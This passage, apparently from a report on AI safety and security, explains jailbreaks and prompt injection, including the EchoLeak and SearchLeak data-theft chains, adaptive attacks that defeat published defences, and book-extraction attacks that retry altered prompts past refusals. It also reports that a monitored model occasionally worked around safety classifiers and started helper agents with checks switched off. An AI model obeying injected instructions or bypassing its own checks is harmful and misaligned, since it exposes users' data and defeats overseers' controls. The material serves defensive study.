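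*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how repeating a request affects the chance of getting at least one harmful answer. The researchers sent 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled tokens according to their probabilities and received each request 10,000 times, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

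With so many attempts, even rare mistakes by the automated grader matter. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 50,000, about 18% of the requests would appear to have failed at least once. Errors at that rate could explain all of Olmo's result, but not all of Llama's.

A large number of honest users can have the same effect as one persistent attacker. Angell and colleagues give the example of a service that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. It will produce one harmful output a day on average, and the chance of at least one on any day is about 63%. Safety teams therefore have to consider rare failures even if they expect no attack.

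Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, developed a way to predict such failures before release in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model shows the unwanted behaviour. Their measures of the risk after release include the *worst-query risk*, which is the highest of these probabilities, and the *aggregate risk*, which is the chance that at least one query triggers the behaviour when each is asked once:

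1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If 10,000 queries each have a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful output, the worst-query risk is 0.01%, but the aggregate risk is about 63%. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities grow predictably as the number of queries increases, so a small test can indicate the risk in a large deployment. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that later queries resemble the test queries, but an attacker who learns from each refusal will send different ones, so the forecasts cannot replace a search for the worst case.

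Some organisations now test for both. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, first tests a model with a harmful request in plain words, which it calls a safety evaluation. It then disguises the same request with an attack technique and measures how much worse the model behaves, which it calls a jailbreak evaluation. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much it costs to find one universal jailbreak, one that works across a whole domain of harmful requests. A provider can learn more about the risk from a determined attacker from this cost than from an average refusal rate, because the attacker needs only one working method.

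Averages can also mislead when there is no attacker. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on medical questions and found the worst failures concentrated in a small set of questions. All 34 models got the same question wrong, and 33 of them gave a high-risk wrong answer. A good average score would not have revealed this problem, and a doctor who checked one model's answer against another's would have been falsely reassured.

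### Disputed definitions

The intent test is hard to use when a failure is first discovered. If the mail assistant has sent a contract to an outside address, the company has to limit the damage before it knows whether the cause was a planted instruction, the employee or a mistake by the model. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), a study of rules for AI agents, says that the same rule can be a safety or a security requirement, depending on the source of risk the person who wrote it had in mind. A rule that nothing may leave the company without approval would stop both the planted instruction and the mistake. Intent still affects how thoroughly the company should test the rule, because an attacker will look for ways around it.

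Major publications also define "safety" and "security" differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines safety as a low likelihood of causing harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". It limits security to resilience against technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code. By these definitions, a criminal who asks a model for attack code creates a safety risk. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, instead places misuse under security, and hallucination, bias and harmful content under safety.

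Lin and colleagues criticised the previous edition of the international report for using "safety" too broadly. They accept that a broad term can suit public debate and high-level policy, but argue that it obscures the difference between accidents and attacks, which call for different methods and expertise. Their argument is strongest for people who build defences, as the checksum example shows. A government that wants to know the total harm AI could cause has less reason to separate accidents from attacks.

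In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In the press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government said the new name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Technology Secretary Peter Kyle nevertheless said that its work "won't change". Ten days later, a minister said in a statement published by Parallel Parliament (2025) that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious actors. The institute's "security" therefore includes failures that the intent test would exclude, and much of what the international report calls safety.

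In November 2026, Singhal argued that much of what AI companies call safety is closer to security. The argument concerns *frontier safety frameworks*, documents in which developers of the most capable models set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and promise safeguards for models that cross them. Singhal starts from an international standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, judged by society's current values. The frameworks instead measure a model against the developer's own policy, concentrate on the model and the controls around it rather than the whole system in use, and do not aim for a level of remaining risk that society has accepted. Singhal compares them to locking a gun in a safe. The gun is secure because only its owner can use it, but people's safety from guns also depends on laws, training and how owners behave.

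This conclusion depends on which test is used. The frameworks resemble security under the boundary test, because they set limits and check whether the model stays inside them, but under the protection test they are mostly about safety, because they aim to prevent a model from helping to cause biological, chemical or cyber attacks on the outside world. Singhal accepts that restricting a model's access to dangerous tools can reduce real risks, and says the argument is about definitions, not about whether the frameworks work. The argument does expose a weakness in the boundary test, however, because a developer can enforce all of its boundaries even if it has set them in the wrong places.

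## Adversarial prompting: jailbreaks and prompt injection

The four tests gave the same result for the stranger's email that hijacks a mail assistant, but different results for the user who coaxes rude text out of a chatbot. The two attacks work in much the same way. Someone writes text that makes a model act against the wishes of the people it is supposed to serve or obey, without needing to break into a server or decrypt a connection. The attacks differ in who attacks whom, which affects who gets hurt and which defences can help.

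### Who attacks whom

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) describes a jailbreak as a user working against the intentions of the model's designer, and a prompt injection as a bad actor making the system depart from what its user intended. Jailbreakers usually want content that could harm the public, while prompt injections tend to harm particular users, for example by stealing or deleting their files or sending email in their name.

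Microsoft further divides prompt injection into direct and indirect forms. In direct injection, the attacker is the person using the model, such as a customer who types text meant to override a shop chatbot's system prompt. In indirect injection, the attacker plants instructions in something the model will read for somebody else, such as a web page, an email, a shared document or the result of a tool call. Attackers can hide these instructions from human readers, for instance by writing them in white on a white background. They can also put them in images or audio if the model accepts those.

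Direct injection overlaps with jailbreaking because the user is the attacker in both. One way to distinguish them is by whose rules the user is trying to break.

| Attack | Attacker | Whose intentions it defeats | Who is most likely to suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | The model's provider | The public, if the model gives dangerous help |
| Direct injection | The user | The application's developer | The company that runs the application |
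| Indirect injection | A third party | The user | The user and the user's employer |

A provider can respond to a persistent jailbreaker by closing the account or checking the person's identity. Neither measure works against indirect injection, because the account belongs to the victim and the attacker may not have one.

Some injections do no damage. Developers put text into a model's input to influence the output, and Microsoft counts an injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as leaked data or an action the user did not intend.

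### One stream of tokens

Security specialists often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, one of the best-known attacks on websites. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C argues that the comparison is dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix exists.

SQL is a language that programs use to give commands to databases. A carelessly built website pastes a visitor's text directly into a command. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL where the site expects a name, the database may run it. Programmers can prevent this with a *parameterised query*. The program gives the database a command with a gap and supplies the visitor's text separately, as a value for the gap. The structure of the command is already fixed, so the database never treats the value as an instruction, whatever it contains.

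A language model has no equivalent of the gap, because the system prompt, the employee's question and the stranger's email all reach it as one sequence of tokens. Developers can put labels around the email and train the model to ignore instructions inside them. But the labels are also tokens, and training only makes the model more likely to treat the text inside them as intended. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate could hide an instruction in a CV, and the model may follow it.

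David C therefore suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable" deputy. A *confused deputy* is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in ordinary software, but David C argues that they cannot fully fix it in a language model and should design the system to assume that attackers will sometimes fool it. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model.

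Jailbreaks exploit the same weakness. The provider's rules influence the model through its training and the system prompt, and a user can write text that outweighs both. However, perfectly separating instructions from data would stop only indirect injection. Jailbreakers enter their text where users are entitled to give instructions, so the model would still have to judge which ones to refuse.

### EchoLeak

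In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's email and files. They called the vulnerability EchoLeak, and it is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs how the attack worked.

The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. The employee does not have to open it. When the employee later asks Copilot a question about work, Copilot's search retrieves the email along with internal documents. Copilot follows the instructions and puts confidential details from those documents in a web address in its answer. The address appears to belong to an image, so the employee's software tries to load it, which sends the details to the attacker's server.

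Several protections should have interrupted this sequence.

| Step | Protection | Why it failed | Where the failure lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email reaches Copilot | A classifier trained to detect injected instructions | The email read like an ordinary request to a human colleague | Model (the classifier) |
| Copilot retrieves it | Separation of outside mail from internal files | The software put both into one prompt | Ordinary software |
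| Copilot reads it | The model's own resistance | The model followed a stranger's instructions | Model |
| Copilot writes the address | A filter that removes links to outside sites | The filter missed an alternative way of writing a link | Ordinary software |
| The image loads | A list of sites from which the page may load content | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch other addresses on request | Ordinary software |

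Copilot could not send email on its own, so the attackers used the display of its answer to get data out. An analyst who lists only an assistant's tools would miss that route. The email also included an instruction not to mention it as a source, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known prompt injection that could steal data from an AI product in commercial use. Researchers demonstrated the attack, but Microsoft reported no evidence that criminals had used it. The company fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Security published the details in June.

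A conventional web security review could have found the incomplete link filter and the overly permissive Teams service. Fixing either would have stopped this attack, but Copilot would still have followed instructions in strangers' emails. Testing the model alone could have revealed that weakness, but not that an attacker could use an image to extract a company's files.

### SearchLeak

A year later, the security company Varonis found a similar chain in Copilot's enterprise search. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes an attack that requires one click on a link. The link leads to a genuine Microsoft address, so tools that screen for suspicious links would let it through. Microsoft rated the vulnerability (CVE-2026-42824) critical and has fixed it.

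The link contained a field for search terms. Copilot treated the contents of this field as a request from the user and carried it out immediately. An attacker could use this field to make Copilot search the victim's mailbox and put the results into the address of an image.

Microsoft's software guarded against this by wrapping Copilot's answer so that the browser would display any web code as plain text. But it added the wrapping only when the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it streamed in, and had already requested the image by then. The list of permitted sites should then have blocked the request, but it included Microsoft's search engine Bing, whose image search would fetch any address it received, including one on the attacker's server.

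Taler classifies the misuse of the search field as the AI-specific part of the chain and the other two flaws as classic web bugs. But that misuse was also partly an ordinary software mistake, because the application treated text from a link as if the user had typed it. Training the model to treat emails and web pages as untrusted would likely have done little to stop it, since this text arrived in the place reserved for the user's request. Requiring the user to press Enter before the search ran would probably have helped more than further training.

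In both attacks, the data left through a trusted Microsoft service that fetched addresses for anyone who asked. Microsoft writes that when it receives a report, it fixes the flaw and looks for variants of it. SearchLeak shows how hard it is to find variants in a large product, where any permitted service that fetches outside addresses can be used to send data out.

### Testing defences against attackers who adapt

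Many developers test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks, but a real attacker will change an attack when it fails. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences with attacks that adapt. In the original evaluations of most of these defences, attackers had success rates close to zero.

Their automated attacks work in a loop. A program proposes wordings, scores how close each comes to the attacker's goal, and uses the most promising to propose the next set. One version uses the target model's internal calculations to choose changes. Another trains a language model to write better attacks, and a third has a language model rewrite the best attempts so far. The researchers also held a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand.

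Each success rate below is the share of test cases in which the attack worked after this search, not the chance that a single message works.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text so that the model can recognise it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 96% |
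| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate detector to screen text | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate detector to screen text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Some of the successful injections presented the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's own task. Repeating the user's request does not help against these injections, because the model carries out the attacker's task as part of fulfilling that request.

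The rows are not a ranking of the defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested them in different ways. They also gave their automated attackers a lot of computing power and let those attacking the detectors see each detector's confidence scores, which a provider can hide. But the human attackers, who had only limited feedback, together succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set.

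Nasr and colleagues conclude that an experiment can never prove a defence robust, only show that determined attempts to break it failed. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, as one layer among several.

### Results for models released in 2026

AI companies now publish the results of prompt injection tests in *system cards*, the documents that describe a new model and its tests. VentureBeat, Digital Applied (2026) and The Decoder report figures from Anthropic's system cards for its Claude models. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for one of its models.

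| Model | Test | Successful attacks | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Coding in a restricted environment, 200 attempts | 0% without extra safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface | Without safeguards: 17.8% at one attempt, 78.6% by 200. With safeguards: 57.1% by 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | Adaptive attacks on coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41%, against 2.09% for Opus 4.8 | Digital Applied |
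| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Browsing the web, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect injection test by the security firm Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0%, against 5.5% for Opus 4.8 | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Sol (October) | OpenAI's tests of direct and indirect injection | 0.01% direct, 2.87% indirect | Cross |

Resistance to adversarial prompting has clearly improved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 was the company's most robust model so far on an external test of indirect prompt injection.

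A buyer can learn little from a single attack success rate without knowing how it was tested. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one setting, but most attacks succeeded in another. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, but this result is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% in scenarios of the same kind. About one in 35 indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Sol, compared with one in 10,000 direct attacks. An average of the two would hide the weakness to indirect attacks, which matters most for a mail assistant.

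Progress can also be uneven within one model. According to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), that model resists instructions in web pages and tool results better than before, but is worse at resisting instructions in text that staff paste into the chat. As with the SearchLeak link, the model may trust hostile text in the user's message because it trusts the user.

Older tests are also becoming too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have largely mastered the common tests. In response, OpenAI trained an automated attacker through *self-play*, in which an attacker and a defender improve by competing. OpenAI uses the attacks this system finds to make new models more robust.

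Independent researchers are building harder tests too. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, has 21 scenarios in which an attacking model sees the defender's replies and changes its approach. Only 0 to 1% of attacks succeeded on the attacker's first message, so a single-message test would make the defenders look almost immune. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor, a security company with a commercial interest in the subject, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

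Jailbreak tests need a different design because they require a judgement about whether an answer is harmful. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used four kinds of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests against Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. It counted a success only when at least four of five judging models agreed, which reduces the grading errors that can inflate counts of rare failures. The models resisted most attacks. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. The two findings are compatible because a jailbreak that sometimes produces a harmful answer may be much less severe than one that reliably produces the most dangerous help.

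### What a one per cent success rate means

Suppose one hostile email has a 1% chance of fooling the mail assistant, and an attacker sends 100 of them. If each attempt is independent of the others, the earlier formula for repeated attempts puts the chance of at least one success at

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

If each email containing a prompt injection has an independent 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is just under 10% with ten emails and above 99% with 500. An attacker can send 500 emails at almost no cost.

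Attempts are independent if knowing the result of one doesn't help predict the next. Real attempts rarely are. A 1% success rate could mean that every email has the same small chance of success, or that one assistant in 100 has a setting that makes it obey every time while the other 99 never do. In the second case, sending 100 emails to the same assistant leaves the chance of success at 1%.

If every attempt against Opus 4.6 on the graphical interface had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would have passed 99% after 24 attempts. The observed rate was only 78.6% after 200 attempts, which suggests that some scenarios were much harder to attack than others.

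Attempts can also depend on one another in ways that favour the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure will write better emails. The attacker usually cannot see how a victim's assistant responds, but may be able to buy access to the same product and practise on it. The first email the victim receives could then have much more than a 1% chance of succeeding.

Customers who use the same model may be vulnerable to the same attacks. Suppose an attacker sends one email to each of 10,000 companies, and each email has a 1% chance of causing a breach. If the outcomes are independent, about 100 companies will suffer a breach. If all the assistants react identically, there is a 99% chance that no company does and a 1% chance that all 10,000 do. The average is 100 breaches in both cases, but a provider or an insurer would need to prepare for them very differently.

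Defenders can also reduce an attacker's chance of success. David C advises organisations to log failed tool calls, because attackers probably need to refine their methods and their early failures may give them away. For example, the company could notice the third email and block the sender before the attacker sends the hundredth.

### Changing the model or limiting the damage

Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. Training and detectors are probabilistic, so they can reduce the 1% in the example but cannot bring it to zero. Deterministic defences are mostly ordinary software that restricts what the model can do after an attacker has manipulated it.

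Stronger filters also interfere with legitimate work. Many successful injections in Nasr and colleagues' tests looked like routine office messages, so a detector sensitive enough to catch them would also flag many genuine messages. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that related filters, which target dangerous requests rather than injections, triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and caught some harmless requests. When Fable 5's filters triggered, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answered instead. Fable 5.1's filters make fewer such mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch, but still trigger more often than Opus 5's.

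David C recommends limiting the damage with a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An outsider cannot open the company's contracts or send mail from an employee's account, so the assistant should not be able to do either after reading an outsider's email. The rule is simple, but it also blocks some useful tasks. For example, an employee may want the assistant to answer a supplier's question using an internal document, which requires it to read both and send a reply.

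CaMeL, designed by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich (2025), is meant to keep more of this usefulness. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to send the accounts department the payment date from a supplier's latest email. One model receives only this request and writes a short program to find the email, extract the date and send it to accounts. A second model, with no access to tools, reads the email and returns the date. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the data against security rules before every action.

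A malicious email can still make the second model return a false date, but it cannot add a step that forwards the contracts, because the program was complete before any model read the email. With this protection, Debenedetti and colleagues' system completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks for agents, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Tasks such as "do what this email asks" are especially hard for this design, because the email has to determine the steps. Microsoft's FIDES also tracks the origin of data to block unsafe actions.

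Another option is to ask the user for approval before acting. Copilot in Outlook can draft a message, but the employee must approve and send it. Microsoft considers this approach very effective in some cases but acknowledges that it makes the product less convenient. The approach also depends on people reading what they approve, which becomes less likely as requests multiply.

A deterministic defence protects only against what its rules cover. The link filter in the EchoLeak case missed a link written in a form its rules didn't cover. The agent must also be unable to bypass or disable the checks. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rare ones in which it started helper agents with the checks switched off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the completions the company monitored,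 and the model was trying to finish the user's task, but an attacker could try to exploit the same behaviour through a hostile email.

Well-placed limits reduce the harm a successful injection does, even if they don't make one less likely. Suppose the mail assistant cannot send messages or open contracts after reading an outsider's email, and its answers cannot load anything from the internet. The attacker with 100 independent attempts still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, but the likely result is now a misleading summary rather than a stolen contract.

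## Privacy and auditability: what a system reveals and what it records

Personal data can leak from an AI system without any hostile email. Someone may find an unprotected database of conversations, a model may repeat text from its training data, or an assistant may show an employee a file that only the personnel department should see. A conventional server review should find the database, but it would probably miss what the model has memorised and which files the assistant is allowed to open, because both can cause leaks while every server works as intended.

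The same company also needs records of what its assistant did. Those records contain people's conversations, so measures that make a system easier to investigate can also put its users at greater risk.

### Three ways for personal data to escape

In January 2025, the cloud security firm Wiz discovered that anyone on the internet could open a DeepSeek database without a password. Fortune (2025) reported that Wiz found the database "within minutes" of starting to look, that it held a large volume of chat history and internal data, and that a visitor could have taken full control of it. The language model played no part in this exposure. Many companies made the same mistake before chatbots existed, and a password and a firewall rule would have prevented it.

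Training adjusts billions of numbers, called *weights*, until the model predicts its training text well. Someone who asks the model the right questions can then recover some of that text from the weights. Securing a database would not stop this kind of leak. The private phone number that Meta's assistant gave out may have been an example.

An assistant can also have more access than the person using it. Suppose the mail assistant also searches the company's shared drive, using its own account, which can open every folder. An employee who cannot open the salary file asks what a colleague earns, and the assistant reads the file and answers. The salary has been disclosed without a break-in, and the employee may not realise that the figure came from a restricted file.

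The application's developer can prevent this by running each search with the employee's permissions. The software has to check those permissions when the employee asks, since an index built last month may include a folder the company has since locked. An instruction in the system prompt not to discuss salaries is a much weaker protection, because the salaries are already in the text the model reads, and a user may be able to get the model to reveal them.

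Data can be exposed even when permissions are correct. Many companies have files that every employee may open but almost nobody knows about, and an assistant's search will find them. EchoLeak worked even though Copilot opened only what the victim was allowed to see, because a stranger's email directed how Copilot used that access.

### Memorisation, membership inference and extraction

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a broad definition of memorisation, under which a model has *memorised* an item of training data if someone can tell from the model that it was trained on that item. This definition covers two attacks that reveal different things.

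*Membership inference* establishes whether a particular record was in the training data. This can be harmful even if the model never repeats the record. If a clinic trained a model on its HIV patients' files, anyone who confirmed that a man's file was among them would learn his diagnosis.

The attack relies on the fact that a model tends to find text from its training more predictable than other text. Predictable text may just be ordinary, though, so a careful attacker compares the model with a second one that was not trained on the record:

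score(x) = log P(x | target model) − log P(x | reference model)

A high score suggests that the target model was trained on record x. Such membership inference attacks have had limited success on the main training data of large language models. Duan and colleagues found in 2024 that the attacks barely beat guessing in most of their tests. The training data is so large that a document used only once changes the model very little, and many documents resemble one another.

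*Training data extraction* gets the model to write out the training data itself. In the standard test, as Ahmed and colleagues describe it, researchers give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from known training text and check whether it continues with exactly the other 50. If general knowledge of the language gave the model an even chance of guessing each token, it would get all 50 right by chance about once in a quadrillion attempts.

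*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises early work in which attackers recovered hundreds of exact training sequences, some rare and sensitive, just by sending prompts and reading the answers. Later studies found that models memorise more as they get larger and as text recurs more often in the training data. In 2023, researchers extracted training data from ChatGPT by asking it to repeat one word forever. After a while, it began to produce passages it had memorised.

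Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the start of a book's opening passage and told it to continue word for word. If the model refused, they altered the instruction at random, for instance by swapping letters for digits or shuffling words, and tried again, up to 10,000 times. Once a reply matched enough of the true text, they kept asking the model to continue until it refused, reached the end or hit a fixed limit on requests. They then measured how much of the book appeared in the output, counting only long passages that were almost identical to the original.

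The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* varied enormously.

| Model | Altered instructions tried | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

Ahmed and colleagues tested 11 books still in copyright. Most experiments recovered 10% of the text or less, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced almost all of two books. Each figure comes from a single run, with different settings for each model, and the researchers warn against using the figures to rank the models. They told the companies about the method in September 2025, and 90 days later it still worked on some of the systems.

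These models refused or stopped because their developers had trained them to or had put filters around them, but they still contained the memorised text. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) describes how *fine-tuning*, or training a finished model further on a smaller collection of text, makes models reproduce this text. After fine-tuning on one author's work, commercial models from three providers reproduced passages by unrelated authors, and they tended to reproduce the same parts of the same books.

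The researchers searched for the recovered passages in two collections of web text totalling more than 8 trillion tokens. About 61% of the passages, and 90% of those longer than 150 words, were in neither. Yet 80 of the 81 test books were in Books3 or LibGen, two collections of pirated books. This suggests that the models learned from complete copies rather than from quotations on websites. The evidence is circumstantial because outsiders cannot inspect the providers' training data.

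Popular novels are easier to extract from a model than most personal data because they occur many times in the training data, while a private address may occur only once. Contact details that have been copied into dozens of online directories are more exposed. Researchers can also check a recovered novel against a printed copy, but they have no reference copy of everyone's private messages, so the shortage of comparable results for personal data is only weak evidence that models do not leak it.

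The risk is higher when a company trains a model on its own files. If the company fine-tuned its assistant on all staff mail, each message might appear in training several times. The weights have no access permissions, so any employee could then try to extract any other employee's mail, however carefully the company restricted access to the mailboxes. Retrieval is safer for this purpose because ordinary software can check permissions before passing any text to the model.

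### What encryption cannot do and what differential privacy promises

TLS encryption keeps data from people on the network who do not have the key, but it does not stop an extraction attack, in which a user with a valid account gets the model to output text it has memorised. The server encrypts that text and the attacker's browser decrypts it, as with any other response.

Encrypting the stored training files does not stop a model from memorising parts of them, because the training software has to read them unencrypted. The model would retain those parts even if the provider deleted every file after training. A filter can block answers that match a list of known books, but a filter for private data is harder to build because the provider would first need a list of the secrets.

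*Differential privacy* limits what training can absorb in the first place. Imagine two training sets, D and D′, that are identical except that one person's record is missing from D′. Training involves random choices, so each set could lead to many different models. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. In plain words, any result is almost as likely without the person's record as with it, so nobody can learn much about that record from the result. The number ε (epsilon) sets how large the difference may be, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases that exceed it.

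The strength of the promise depends on ε. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a man's record was in the training data. Ignoring δ, the table gives the highest certainty the attacker could reach by studying the model, whatever the method.

| ε | Highest possible certainty |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

A vendor who advertises differential privacy without giving ε has promised very little. The limits that ε sets are for the worst case, however, and real attacks usually achieve less.

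The usual training method calculates how far each example would shift the weights, caps that shift, and adds random noise to the total before changing the model. This keeps any single example from having a clearly detectable effect, but the noise also hides some of what the developer wants the model to learn. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a billion-parameter model trained this way with ε of at most 2. Google said that such methods produced models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier.

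The guarantee covers a defined unit, which for VaultGemma was a sequence of 1,024 tokens. If someone's phone number is in k sequences, the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε). With ε = 2 and k = 20, the factor is e^40, which is too large to guarantee any meaningful protection. Developers can define the unit as everything one person wrote, but they need to know who wrote each text, and web text rarely has reliable author labels.

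Differential privacy also covers only what a model learns in training. It does not protect a salary file that the assistant retrieves and places in the prompt. A review should therefore assess the training data separately from the data that the application supplies during use.

### What an audit has to establish

*Auditability* is the degree to which others can later establish what a system did, on whose instruction and with what data. If a contract leaves the company from an employee's account, for example, investigators need to know what happened, including which files the assistant opened, what it sent and who instructed it. If the customer named in the contract sues, a third party who trusts neither the company nor the software vendor must be able to check the answers.

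Many applications log the time, user and question for each request. That may be enough for a conventional program, because investigators can rerun it on the same input and see what it does. Rerunning the input is much less reliable with a language model.

The model usually picks its words partly at random, so a second run may give a different answer. Answers can still differ with the randomness switched off. In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one question to a Qwen model 1,000 times, with the model always choosing the most likely token, and received 80 different answers. Servers process several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which the server adds up numbers. This causes tiny rounding differences that can change which token is most likely, and the rest of the answer depends on that token.

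An investigator who begins a year after an incident may also find that the model involved is no longer available and only its successors remain. Ahmed and colleagues noticed in November 2025 that Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface, less than three months after they reported their results to the company.

The log of requests may not contain the instruction. If the instruction came from a stranger's message, the log will contain only the employee's harmless question, and deleting that message destroys the evidence. The application therefore has to record more than the requests when it handles them.

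| Record | What investigators can establish with it |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Which system produced the answer |
| Complete text given to the model, with the origin of each part | Whether the employee or someone else supplied an instruction |
| Every file opened, recorded by the software that opened it | What data the assistant had |
| Tool calls and any approvals | What the assistant did and who agreed to it |
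| A copy that the assistant and its administrators cannot alter | Whether the record is still complete |

Even the complete text shows only that a hostile instruction was present. The model might have forwarded the contract because it misinterpreted the employee's request. If the same model is still available, investigators can run the task many times with and without the stranger's message. If the model forwards the contract in 60 of 100 runs with the message and in none without it, the message is very probably the cause. Asking the model why it forwarded the contract is a poor substitute for this test, because its explanation is also generated text.

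The origin of the log matters to the third party as much as its contents, because a company could edit its own records before handing them over. Luo and colleagues proposed response signatures as a defence against hostile relays. These signatures would also help here by tying each tool call to the provider that issued it.

### The gap in Copilot's audit log

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes used a file without properly recording it in the audit log, as he describes in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. Normally, when an employee asks Copilot to summarise a report, the log records that Copilot read it. According to heise online's *AI assistant*, a user could prevent this by asking for a summary without a link to the document. Copilot still gave the summary, but the log entry was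 empty. According to Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025), the entry lacked the name of the file.

An employee planning to join a competitor could have read confidential plans this way without leaving evidence. Doing so required no special skill. An honest user who disliked links could have caused the same gap, so companies may have incomplete records even if nobody tried to hide anything.

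Microsoft fixed the fault in August 2025, but heise online reports that it did not inform the affected customers or the public. The failure to inform them may have done more lasting damage than the fault, because customers who don't know about the gap will take a file's absence from the log for the first half of 2025 as evidence that nobody opened it.

Leaving out a link changed the record, which suggests that the software logged the documents Copilot cited rather than the ones it opened. If so, a user's wording could affect what was logged. The component that fetches the file should create the audit record, because neither the user's wording nor the model's output can stop it from recording the access.

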